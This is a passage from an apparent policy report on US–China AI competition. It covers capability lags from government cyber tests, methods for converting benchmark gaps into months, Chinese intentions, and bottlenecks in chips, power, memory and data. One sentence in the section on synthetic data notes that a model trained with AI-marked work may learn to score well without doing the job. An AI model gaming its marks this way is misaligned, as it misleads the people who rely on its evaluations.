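|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5, August 2025 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | AISI, long attacks | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
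| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | AISI, long attacks | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | About 4 months |

Moonshot's models show how quickly such estimates can change. CAISI found in late 2025 that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release. It scored 93.1% on one mathematics test, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8%, but only 40% on a set of hacking challenges where GPT-5 scored 73.5%. Kimi K3 followed in July 2026. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested only its hacking ability in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

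In one test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). It never gained full control of the target, whereas the American models did for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it was already dangerous to a small, badly defended network.

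The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, might explain why Kimi scores well in general but is weak at hacking. American companies block answers about advanced attacks, so a model trained on the remaining answers would not learn those skills. The House Homeland Security Committee also argued that much of China's apparent progress comes from abilities extracted from American models, often through fraudulent accounts.

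If this is right, Chinese developers depend partly on the American models they are trying to match, and might fall further behind if American companies stopped the copying. But Moonshot closed much of the gap in hacking within about three months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the new model matched an American model from June on three simulated networks with stronger security. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network. Copying blocked answers seems a poor explanation for that improvement, so officials should not count on a dependence on distillation to keep Chinese models behind.

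### Converting a gap into months

Test scores mean little to a minister, so analysts often translate them into time. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, the calculation is

lag in months = 12 × gap in points ÷ points gained per year

A model 7 points below the frontier is therefore 12 × 7 ÷ 14 = 6 months behind. An error of 3 points in the gap changes this estimate by about 2.5 months, giving a range of roughly 3.5 to 8.5 months. If each model's score is uncertain by 3 points and the errors are independent, the gap is uncertain by about 4.2 points, or more than 3.5 months.

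A gap in months is easier to interpret than a percentage, because the percentage depends on where the scale begins. On Epoch's scale, a gap of 7 points is only about 4% of a score of 160, but it corresponds to half a year. Caixin Global reported that Stanford's index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, which does not necessarily mean they are nearly tied.

Estimates of a rival's lag also depend on the method used, because developers release models in jumps. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 describes three ways to date a lagging model: by the nearest frontier model above it, by the nearest one below it, or by comparing smooth trend lines. He prefers the last. Epoch AI gave Kimi K3, for example, a score of 157.3, between two American models that had held the record. GPT-5.4 Pro, just above it, came out 4.4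 months before Kimi K3, and GPT-5.3 Codex, just below it, came out 5.3 months before. Epoch's trend implies a frontier score of about 163 in mid-July, which puts Kimi K3 about five months behind.

The three methods agree fairly well here, and the differences between them matter less than the uncertainty in the model's own score. Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. The low end puts the model about seven months behind and the high end about three, measured against the same trend.

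The methods do not always agree. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points and an average of four months. At a rate of 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months. Epoch also compared the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. An official could report the same 8-point gap as four, seven or eight and a half months, and should say which method produced the figure.

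Unreleased models widen the error further, because both sides may have better models than they have released. Suppose public releases show a six-month American lead. If American laboratories keep their best models private for three months and Chinese ones publish at once, the real lead is nine months. If the Chinese laboratories wait three months and the American ones publish at once, it is three. Testing agreements can give the American government a good idea of how long its own laboratories wait, but it would need intelligence to learn how long Chinese ones do.

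The rate of progress may also change. A 7-point gap is a lag of more than eight months at 10 points a year, and about four months at 20. If recursive improvement took hold in one country, the lag in months could become misleading. Suppose the leader doubled its pace to 28 points a year while the rival continued at 14. After a year, the gap would have tripled from 7 points to 21, but the lag would have grown only from six months to nine, because the leader would have passed the rival's current level nine months earlier. A committee that looked only at the lag would underestimate how far the two had separated. Assessors should therefore report the gap in both points and months, along with the pace they assumed.

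The lag also does not predict when the rival will catch up. A rival six months behind will reach the leader's present level in six months only if it keeps improving at the leader's recent pace, and by then the leader will probably have moved on. The lag is most useful for defence, because planners can use it to estimate how long hospitals and banks have to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes available to anyone who can download a model. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, and a planner who needs to be safe should assume four.

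### Underestimates and overestimates

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later, the chip company Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. Banks wrote that DeepSeek had caught much of the national security community by surprise.

Officials could have seen R1 coming from public information. DeepSeek had shown a preview of its reasoning model in November 2024 and published V3, the model underneath R1, in December. But the speed of the improvement from V3 to R1 was hard to predict. R1 came out 25 days after V3 and scored nearly 7 points higher on Epoch's index, a gain that would take nearly six months at the frontier's usual pace. An analyst who extrapolated a smooth trend from the company's earlier models would have missed this, but might have anticipated it by asking what would happen if DeepSeek applied OpenAI's new reasoning methods to V3.

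The surprise then led some people to overestimate DeepSeek. R1 was still 3 points behind OpenAI's o1, or about two and a half months by the formula, and the widely quoted training cost covered only part of what DeepSeek had spent.

Something similar happened with Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American leaders had taken comfort in estimates that the US was six to 12 months ahead, and that the new model had beaten the best from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website users see). Within a week, the two governments' testers found it far behind at hacking. Epoch's scores put it about 5 points behind the American record-holder. The lead had shrunk but not disappeared, so both the earlier comfort and the headline went too far. A testing team that can publish a first result within days is valuable mainly when a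 new model prompts claims like these.

The missile gap is a well-known American overestimate of a rival's technology. In February 1960, the intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by the middle of 1961. John F. Kennedy made the supposed Soviet lead an issue in that year's presidential election. In September 1961, using photographs from Corona satellites, the agencies cut their estimate of existing launchers to 10 to 25.

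Analysts knew fairly well what Soviet factories could produce but had much less evidence of what Soviet leaders had decided to build. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged overestimates by boasting that his country was producing missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, produced some of the highest estimates. Analysts could make the same errors about AI if they treat a large data centre as proof of an AGI project, accept a founder's boast to investors, or work for an office whose budget grows with the threat.

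Corona satellite photographs settled the missile question because launchers are large and stay in place. Photographs can't settle a dispute about AI as clearly, because a model is a file that fits on a few disks. Assessors therefore have to compare each forecast with the next model their rival releases, and correct themselves more often.

### Whether China's leaders are racing for AGI

A rival's capabilities do not show its intentions, and American observers disagree about what China's leaders want. The Special Competitive Studies Project thought the United States and China were openly competing for leadership in AGI. Its memo cited the two Beijing institutes with that goal and President Xi's statements on leading the world in AI by 2030.

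Other evidence supports this view. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company's goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive said in 2025 that AGI would be only a step towards superintelligence. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", and in the months after ChatGPT appeared the leaders may well have meant the second. The companies' statements are clearer, but they don't establish that the government shares their goal.

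China's published plans focus more on applications. In its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets for the adoption of AI devices and agents of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. At the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, China similarly spoke of AI helping every industry and narrowing the digital divide for poorer countries, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). The US House Homeland Security Committee, which is unsympathetic to Beijing, described a strategy of using cheap open-weight models to make foreign customers dependent on Chinese technology. This strategy for winning markets would make sense even if AGI never arrived.

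The applications view seems better supported as an account of official policy so far. But that policy may partly reflect a shortage of computing power, which gives a government good reason to emphasise the uses of AI over an expensive race to build the largest models. The government could change its mind if chips became plentiful. Applying AI and building AGI also overlap, because a company that sells AI agents to factories uses much of the same research as one trying to build AGI.

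Officials could look for evidence that distinguishes the two explanations. A race for AGI would be more likely if the state moved scarce chips from many companies to one laboratory, stopped leading researchers from publishing, or put a senior official in charge of a secret project. Restricting foreign access to the best models would be weaker evidence, since Beijing might do that just to make customers pay.

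Overestimating a rival's progress or ambitions can help start a race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh makes this argument in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which questions the evidence that China's government is racing for AGI or superintelligence. If Washington starts a crash programme because it wrongly believes Beijing already has one, Beijing may respond by starting its own. Each government would then have real evidence that the other is racing, and both would have less time for safety testing.

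Chinese readers are already suspicious of American assessments. Huxiu republished a translated report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which put China's lag at three to 12 months and warned of military, cyber and biological risks. Its editors told readers that such warnings ultimately serve as lobbying to suppress China. They presented the report as the work of "hawks", though its estimate of the lag agrees quite well with the government tests.

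Playing down the threat would be no safer. The House Homeland Security Committee reported an American developer's claim that Z.ai's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The developer has a commercial interest in such warnings, but AISI's results make the claim plausible. Banks have to defend themselves against Z.ai's model regardless of Xi Jinping's views on AGI.

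The Steering Committee should therefore estimate capability and intent separately, and state its confidence in each estimate. It has good evidence that published Chinese models are months rather than years behind. It has much weaker evidence about what China's leaders would do with a lead, and a recommendation for a Manhattan Project would depend mostly on what they would do.

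## Finding the bottlenecks in chips, power, data and software

American and Chinese laboratories can train only the AI systems that their chips, electricity, data and methods allow, whatever national leaders intend. The bottleneck is whichever of these limits progress at a given time. The U.S. Congress told the Steering Committee to study infrastructure needs and new chip designs, but did not mention training data.

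The usual method is to list the inputs, estimate how much of each a developer could obtain by a given date, and convert every estimate into the same unit, the largest model the developer could train. The smallest result is the binding limit:

largest training run = the smallest of (power limit, chip limit, data limit, time limit)

Suppose a country has enough electricity for a training run of 10<sup>28</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP) but only enough chips for 10<sup>27</sup>. Another power station would not help it train a larger model until it had ten times as many chips. Comparing inputs this way can therefore keep a minister from spending money on the wrong one. But it can only find bottlenecks among the inputs that analysts list, and they tend to forget inputs such as electricians and planning permission.

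### The hardware sum

Analysts can estimate the size of a training run by multiplying four numbers:

training compute = chips × operations per second × share used × seconds

A 100-day run on 100,000 chips would use about 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. This assumes each chip can do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100 at 16-bit precision. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the calculation uses 40% of their full speed. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, which makes the total 100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 8,640,000.

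Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,000 H100s for 72 days. For that run, this method gives 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which matches the figure in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a 2024 study by Epoch AI.

If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, 100,000 chips need 140 megawatts (MW). In 2024 Epoch AI used 1.7 kilowatts, which also covers cooling and power distribution and raises the total to 170 MW. One gigawatt (GW) could therefore support about 700,000 chips if it is for the computing equipment alone, but about 590,000 if it has to power the entire site. An official who reads about a "one-gigawatt data centre" should find out which the figure refers to.

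The figure for power per H100-equivalent also goes out of date as chips improve. The largest data centre by computing capacity, Colossus 2 in Memphis, is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Its computing equipment can draw about 946 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. That works out to 0.63 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so an analyst who still assumed 1.4 when estimating computing capacity from power would miss more than half of it. A single 100-day run using the whole site would perform about 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

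### Working backwards from a satellite photograph

Intelligence analysts can do this calculation in reverse to estimate the most a rival could have trained at a site they have observed. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a campus in Inner Mongolia had 170 MW of power for computing in August 2026. Epoch judged which buildings were running from signs such as cars parked outside and blurred colour on the cooling-tower fans, which shows that the fans are turning.

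At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 170 MW would support about 121,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates 81,000, because Huawei's Ascend chips do less computation per watt. In 100 days at 40% use, 81,000 H100-equivalents could complete a training run of about 2.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Epoch expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a fair range is 2.0 to 3.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

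This estimate is for a typical run. A determined developer could train for longer, so an upper limit needs more generous assumptions. The largest publicly known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, according to the online profile *Epoch AI*. Horinger could match it in about six months. In a full year, the site would reach only about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, or twice that if its chips could train at 8-bit precision. Analysts could therefore be fairly confident that nobody had trained a 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP model there.

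They could not rule out that Huawei had linked Horinger to other sites, or tell from the power supply alone how fast the threat was growing. Epoch AI expects Horinger's power to double by early 2028 but its computing capacity to rise by only about three-quarters. Ability can also grow under a limit on FLOP, since a better training method gets more from the same chips.

### The 2024 forecast for 2030

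Epoch AI's 2024 study applied the method to the whole industry, to assess whether the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold each year until 2030. The largest at the time used about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and six years of that growth would bring this to 2 × 10<sup>29</sup>. Epoch AI concluded that a run of this size would probably be feasible, and that it would exceed GPT-4 in scale by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2.

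| Input | What a developer might have by 2030 | Largest run that would allow (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10<sup>28</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> |
| Power across linked campuses | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10<sup>29</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> |
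| Latency | Links between chips no faster than in 2024 | 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> to 10<sup>32</sup> |

The study estimated that power was the tightest limit, followed by chips, but the ranges overlap too much to establish that power would be the first constraint. Giving a minister the probability that each input will be the bottleneck is safer than naming a single one.

Two years later, the power forecast looks sound. The biggest training run Epoch considered in detail had needed 27 MW. By November 2026, the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle had about 1,037 MW for computing, reaching the low end of the forecast's single-campus range four years early. Microsoft's Wisconsin site, the largest on Epoch's list of projects under construction, should reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

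Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the doubling time of the single-site power record at ten months since mid-2024. Going from 1,037 to 2,263 MW by the second quarter of 2028 would be slower, with a doubling time of about 16 months. Either developers will start larger projects very soon and build them unusually fast, or single sites are beginning to run into limits.

The chip forecast has also held up. The study projected that the number of AI chips produced would grow by 30% to 100% a year and that chips would become 44% faster each year. Together, these rates would multiply computing power by 1.9 to 2.9 a year. Since 2024 it has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year. The study also estimated that a training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would require about 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide, of which one laboratory might get a fifth. The figures Liang reported imply that the world already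 had about 44 million in 2026.

Latency, the least familiar item in the table, sets a minimum duration for a training run, however many chips the developer buys. Developers feed training data to a model in batches and must finish each batch before starting the next. Larger models take longer over each batch because the data passes through more layers, and beyond a certain size, making the batches bigger hardly helps. This estimate is untested, since Grok 4's run was some 6,000 times smaller than the low end of the estimated range. Training on long tasks may also cause delays that the study did not consider. If an AI agent needs a day to attempt a task, a 100-day run allows at most 100 rounds in which the model learns from its attempts and tries again.

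The study's weakest assumption was that a leading company could devote about 80% of its computing capacity to one training run. A later Epoch AI study with the Electric Power Research Institute found that AI's power use was divided about equally between training, experiments and serving users. If only a third of the capacity is available for training, the largest run shrinks by a factor of 2.4, even with the same power stations and chips.

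### Packaging, then memory

An AI chip needs logic circuits to do the arithmetic, stacks of high-bandwidth memory to supply them with data, and advanced packaging to join the two with very dense wiring. A shortage of any one delays the finished product.

The 2024 study identified packaging and memory as the immediate constraints, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) shows that packaging ran short first, then memory. In late 2024 and early 2025, the four main American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used nearly all the advanced packaging that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could supply. Packaging became easier to get after TSMC expanded, but by the second half of 2025 the same four companies were using almost all the world's high-bandwidth memory. They used only about 11% of the most advanced logic production, so they could still get more of it by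 outbidding the makers of phones and computers.

Prices rose with the shortage. The four companies' spending on components grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase. Epoch AI found that memory's share of this spending rose from 52% to 63% in two years.

In May 2026, Epoch expected the memory shortage to last through 2027. By October, the South Korean manufacturer SK Hynix was predicting that it would last until 2030 (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026). The company benefits when customers expect memory to stay scarce, because they then sign long contracts at high prices. But many customers evidently believe the prediction, since they have already committed to buying more than half of what SK Hynix can produce in 2027 and 2028 (Evertiq, *SK hynix expects memory shortage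 to last through 2030*, 2026).

Advanced logic may be the next bottleneck. Nvidia's new Rubin chips use a more advanced manufacturing process, and AI companies will have to compete harder with other chip buyers for access to it.

China's bottleneck is different, partly because American export controls restrict its purchases of memory. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia had 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and expected the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese factories expanded. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Stricter controls on memory might therefore hurt Huawei a good deal in 2027 but less in 2029, when the performance of its chips may be the greater constraint. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, it would produce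 only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

Memory also affects how many people can use AI. A model has to read its weights and the conversation so far from memory to write each token, a piece of text averaging a little less than a word. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips at the end of 2025 could have produced 20 billion tokens a second when running a large open-weight model on short requests, but only 500 million a second on the long requests typical of AI agents.

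Demand was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second and growing about tenfold a year, while capacity was growing 3.4-fold. There may already have been too few chips for long requests, but for short ones even the high estimate of demand would not have exceeded supply until about the middle of 2027. These figures are rough because Blackwell chips made up only about 40% of the world's computing power and many users are content with smaller models. Still, a laboratory may postpone its next training run if customers will pay to use every chip it owns.

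### Electricity, grid connections and local opposition

*A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026) cites the insurance broker Howden's figures that American data centres' demand for power is growing by 19% a year and the grid by 2%. The comparison is somewhat misleading because the two percentages apply to very different amounts. In its 2024 study, Epoch put American data centres' average consumption at about 20 GW and the country's average output at 477 GW. At those levels, data centres' demand would grow by about 4 GW a year and the grid by more than 9 GW. If both rates continued, growth in data centres' demand would not absorb the grid's entire annual increase until about 2030.

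The more immediate problem is delivering electricity. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, by Gillett (2026), argues that America has enough power for its data centres but struggles to get it to them. The waiting times in the 2024 study support this. A gas plant takes less than two years to build, and a new transformer takes up to two years to arrive. New power plants had recently waited an average of five years to connect to the grid, and a long transmission line typically takes about ten years.

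Arshad reports that companies have responded by building their own gas plants. This avoids the wait for a grid connection, but it creates a need for pipelines, turbines and workers to install them. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, found that shortages of equipment and skilled labour were threatening even projects backed by large technology companies. Some developers were agreeing to vary when they draw power, which lets a utility connect them without adding capacity for the year's peak demand.

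In November 2026, voters went against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. A developer that loses in one county can usually try another, so these votes are more likely to delay construction than to stop it. But a year's delay is expensive when the chips inside will be out of date within three years. The places that welcome data centres also may not have spare power.

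Epoch's 2024 study described political constraints as possibly "malleable", especially with government support. That may prove true of permits for power stations, which national and state governments can speed up, but it seems less likely to be true of what local people will accept.

### How much text is left

Language models learn first from text that people have written, and each generation has needed more of it. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022; later updated with figures for 2024) estimated when the public supply would run out.

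The paper's estimate starts with Google's index, which contains an estimated 250 billion web pages. An average page has some 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. These figures give roughly 440 trillion tokens. The paper's full calculation, which allows for uncertainty in each number, has a median of 510 trillion and a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Villalobos and colleagues made two adjustments to this figure to estimate the usable stock. Much web text is junk, and they judged that developers could use 10% to 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without harming their models. But a model can learn from the same text more than once, and they assumed that repetition could multiply the value of the data by three to five. The adjustments nearly cancel out, leaving about 400 trillion tokens.

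The largest training sets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens and had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate they would reach 400 trillion in 4.2 years, which is why the median forecast for using up the stock was 2028. The full range was 2026 to 2032.

Analysts can convert the stock into compute with a standard approximation:

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

A developer uses compute most efficiently by training on about 20 tokens for each of the model's parameters, or weights, so 400 trillion tokens would suit a model with 20 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, a hundred times as much as Grok 4 took. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, as it has since 2020, developers will reach that size around 2028.

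The forecast period has therefore begun, but nobody outside the laboratories can say how much text remains, because the laboratories seldom publish the size of their training sets. In a 2024 study, Epoch guessed that images and video might triple the supply of data, but it was unsure whether training on video would make a model better at reasoning.

### Making new data

Developers can also use AI to generate synthetic data, which is useful when checking an answer is easier than producing one. For example, a model might write a thousand versions of a program, and the developer would test them and train the next model on the thirty that work. Epoch estimated that replacing natural text in this way would roughly double the compute needed for a given model, because generating the data would take about as much compute as training on it. Developers who run short of text would therefore need more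 chips.

Many developers now use the check directly in training. The model attempts a problem many times, a program marks the answers, and the training process makes the successful approaches more likely. This requires problems and reliable marking programs rather than trillions of words. Progress on Epoch's index has been faster since the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, which suggests that this kind of training has made text less of a constraint than Villalobos and colleagues could have assumed.

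How far reasoning training can go is disputed. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post on the limits of scaling, notes signs that current reasoning training mostly brings out abilities the model had already acquired from text. If so, the supply of text still matters, and the post warns that if progress stalls before AI reaches some crucial level, further progress could take decades. Reasoning training is also harder to apply to many important jobs because there is no reliable way to mark the work. For example, a program can check a proof but not whether a peace proposal is wise. AI can mark such work, but a model trained this way may learn to get high marks without doing the job well.

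Governments have data that no developer can find on the web. Moolenaar's amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives would have directed the Pentagon to plan "data foundries" to manage government, commercial and synthetic data, along with "artificial intelligence factories" and energy sources. He did not define a data foundry, but it would presumably collect and clean records, control access to them and produce synthetic examples where real ones are scarce.

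Such records would do little to relieve the general shortage. Ten million 2,500-word reports would contain about 31 billion tokens, less than one ten-thousandth of the usable public stock. But they could help the Pentagon train a model for a job that public data hardly covers. A maintenance log can note which part failed, what the mechanic tried and whether the vehicle then worked, which gives the model problems with checkable answers. The Pentagon would have to protect the model as carefully as the records, because people can sometimes extract training data from a model, and an enemy could learn from a log of failures which vehicles break down.

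### Measuring progress in software

Better software lets a developer train an equally good model with fewer operations. Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a given level of performance requires each year.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected more than 200 results for language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of predicting text. They fitted a statistical model that separated the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods. The compute needed for a given score had halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of five to 14 months. After *t* months,

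compute needed = original compute × 2<sup>−t/8</sup>

After two years, a developer would need only an eighth as much computing power, so a run that once took 100,000 chips for 100 days would take 12,500 chips for the same time. Estimates of the two-year saving range from three to 28 times. Horinger's 2.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 2026 might therefore be worth between about 9 × 10<sup>26</sup> and 8 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP at 2024 standards.

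Later work suggests that there may be no single rate of algorithmic progress. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested well-known improvements on small models and surveyed published estimates for others. Together these improvements explained a gain of less than 100 times, compared with the roughly 22,000 times that earlier estimates implied between 2012 and 2023. Most of the difference came from the move to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Its advantage over older designs grows with the size of the training run.

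If the biggest software gains appear only at large scale, a small laboratory that copies the leaders' methods will gain less from them. The halving time would then overstate how quickly a country with few chips could catch up through better software.

Progress in running models efficiently is even less uniform. According to the profile *Epoch AI*, the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level chosen. An official who needs one number should ask for the rate on tasks similar to the government's own priorities. The newest methods are also secret, so outsiders usually learn about an efficiency gain only after someone releases a model that uses it.

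### Abilities that current systems lack

Some researchers think that AGI is held back more by missing abilities than by the size of computers. If they are right, an assessment that counts only chips and megawatts could overestimate or underestimate how close AGI is. AGI might stay out of reach despite huge data centres, or one discovery might make it possible on existing computers.

Continual learning is the ability to keep learning from experience without forgetting earlier skills. A new employee improves over months on the job, but a model's weights normally stay fixed after training. Developers can release frequent updates, and an AI agent can write instructions for its successor, but neither is quite the same as learning. There is little public evidence on continual learning, and it is the most likely real gap in AI abilities in 2026.

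Long-term memory is a closely related problem, on which GPT-5 scored zero in the 2025 assessment by Hendrycks and colleagues. The common workaround is to store notes and put the relevant ones, or the entire history, into the model's input. Whether this is good enough depends partly on how much time and hardware it takes. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* summarises tests from September 2026 in which the delay before GPT-5.6 began to answer rose with the square of the input's length, so ten times as much history would mean roughly 100 times the wait. For two Claude 5 models, the delay rose almost in proportion to the length. Better software had therefore relaxed one limit on long inputs, but they still occupy a lot of scarce memory chips, so the lack of long-term memory has become partly a hardware problem.

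Reliability limits long jobs because small errors add up. If an AI gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it will finish a 50-step job without error only about 60% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the figure rises to 95%. METR found that the best models succeed half the time on tasks of up to 27 hours. That is remarkable progress, but few ministries could use a system that fails half the time.

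Open-ended work is still harder for AI models, as Epoch found when it tested six of them on its own staff's tasks. But METR reported in November 2026 that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, so this looks more like a delay than a fixed limit.

Guessing is another kind of unreliability. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed on only 4% of the questions it could not answer correctly, compared with 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers can evidently train a model to decline to answer instead of guessing, so frequent guessing may reflect a developer's priorities more than a limit of the technology.

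An assessor should therefore ask how to test for each supposedly missing ability, whether a workaround is good enough for the job, and how many chips and how much power the workaround needs. Continual learning may still prove hard, even though critics have called many limits of language models permanent that the next release overcame.

### Why bottlenecks move

A shortage raises prices, which attracts investment. Customers have offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the costly machines that print circuits on silicon. They have also turned to substitutes for Nvidia's products. Measured by computing power, shipments of the Google chips that Broadcom helps to make doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

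Data centres can also be built faster than forecasters expect. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued that larger data centres would take longer to build, and its main example was Meta's Hyperion campus, then due in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch now expects Hyperion to reach about 1.6 GW in 2028, more than a year earlier, and estimates that a gigawatt site usually takes about two years to build. The general argument may still be right for the next tenfold increase.

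Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, warns that the rush to expand memory production could end in overcapacity. A government that subsidises a memory factory today may see it open during a glut, while AI developers are short of something else.

Software offers the broadest substitute for hardware. If the eight-month halving time holds, a laboratory that loses half its chips could make up the loss with about eight months of algorithmic progress. AI that speeds up AI research could shorten that time. Substitution has limits, because extra logic on a chip is useless without memory to supply it with data, and no algorithm can run without electricity. Greater efficiency may not reduce the demand for chips either, since people find more uses for AI as it gets cheaper.

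Financing could also become a bottleneck. Epoch AI reported that five large American technology companies were on course to spend more on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026 than they generated in cash from their operations. However, according to a case study of Anthropic in the same collection of research, financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

A less obvious limit is the leading laboratories' share of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of global AI compute in 2025, so they have been able to grow faster than the total by taking capacity from others. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that this can't continue indefinitely. If their compute use grew fivefold each year while the world's stock grew 3.3-fold, a 25% share would reach 100% in about three and a half years. Their growth would have to slow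 to the pace of chip production well before then.

Forecasting is still possible despite these complications. A shortage is a hard limit until new supply can be built, and after that, availability depends mostly on price. For example, nobody can bring a new memory factory into production by next spring, but the supply of memory can change a great deal by 2031.

In its January 2027 report, the Steering Committee could say with some confidence that memory will constrain American developers through 2027. It could name grid connections and advanced logic as the most likely constraints for 2028 and 2029, with a probability for each. For later years, it would do better to describe several possible bottlenecks and the signs of each, such as memory prices, waiting times for transformers and the size of the next sites under construction. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still expects current trends to continue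 until the end of the decade. It lists changes in investors' mood and tight regulation among the most credible reasons they might not, and a calculation of chip supply would miss both.

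## Mapping the pathways from narrow AI to AGI

Officials need to know the pathways, or technical routes, by which developers hope to get from today's AI to AGI before they can judge which bottlenecks matter. For example, a shortage of memory chips would delay a laboratory that hopes to reach AGI by building ever larger language models, but would matter much less to one that expects a new learning method to work on existing machines.

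A pathway to AGI is a chain of causes, and each link can fail. Assessors should write out the chain, collect evidence for each link, and choose an early sign that the next link is holding. They should also decide in advance what result would count against the whole pathway, because its enthusiasts can explain away a disappointment afterwards.

One AGI system could draw on all the technologies that the U.S. Congress listed in Section 1535, so they are not all rival routes. Frontier models and world models are kinds of AI system, and agentic algorithms are ways of using them. Neuromorphic computing and new chip designs are mainly hardware, while cognitive science is a source of ideas. Two routes that matter a great deal to the leading laboratories are only implicit in the list: continued scaling with training on checkable tasks, and AI that automates AI research.

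### Larger models, world models and agents

Developers on the scaling route train a larger model on more data, then have it practise on tasks with checkable answers. They hope the skills it gains, such as planning and correcting its own mistakes, will carry over to work that nobody can mark automatically.

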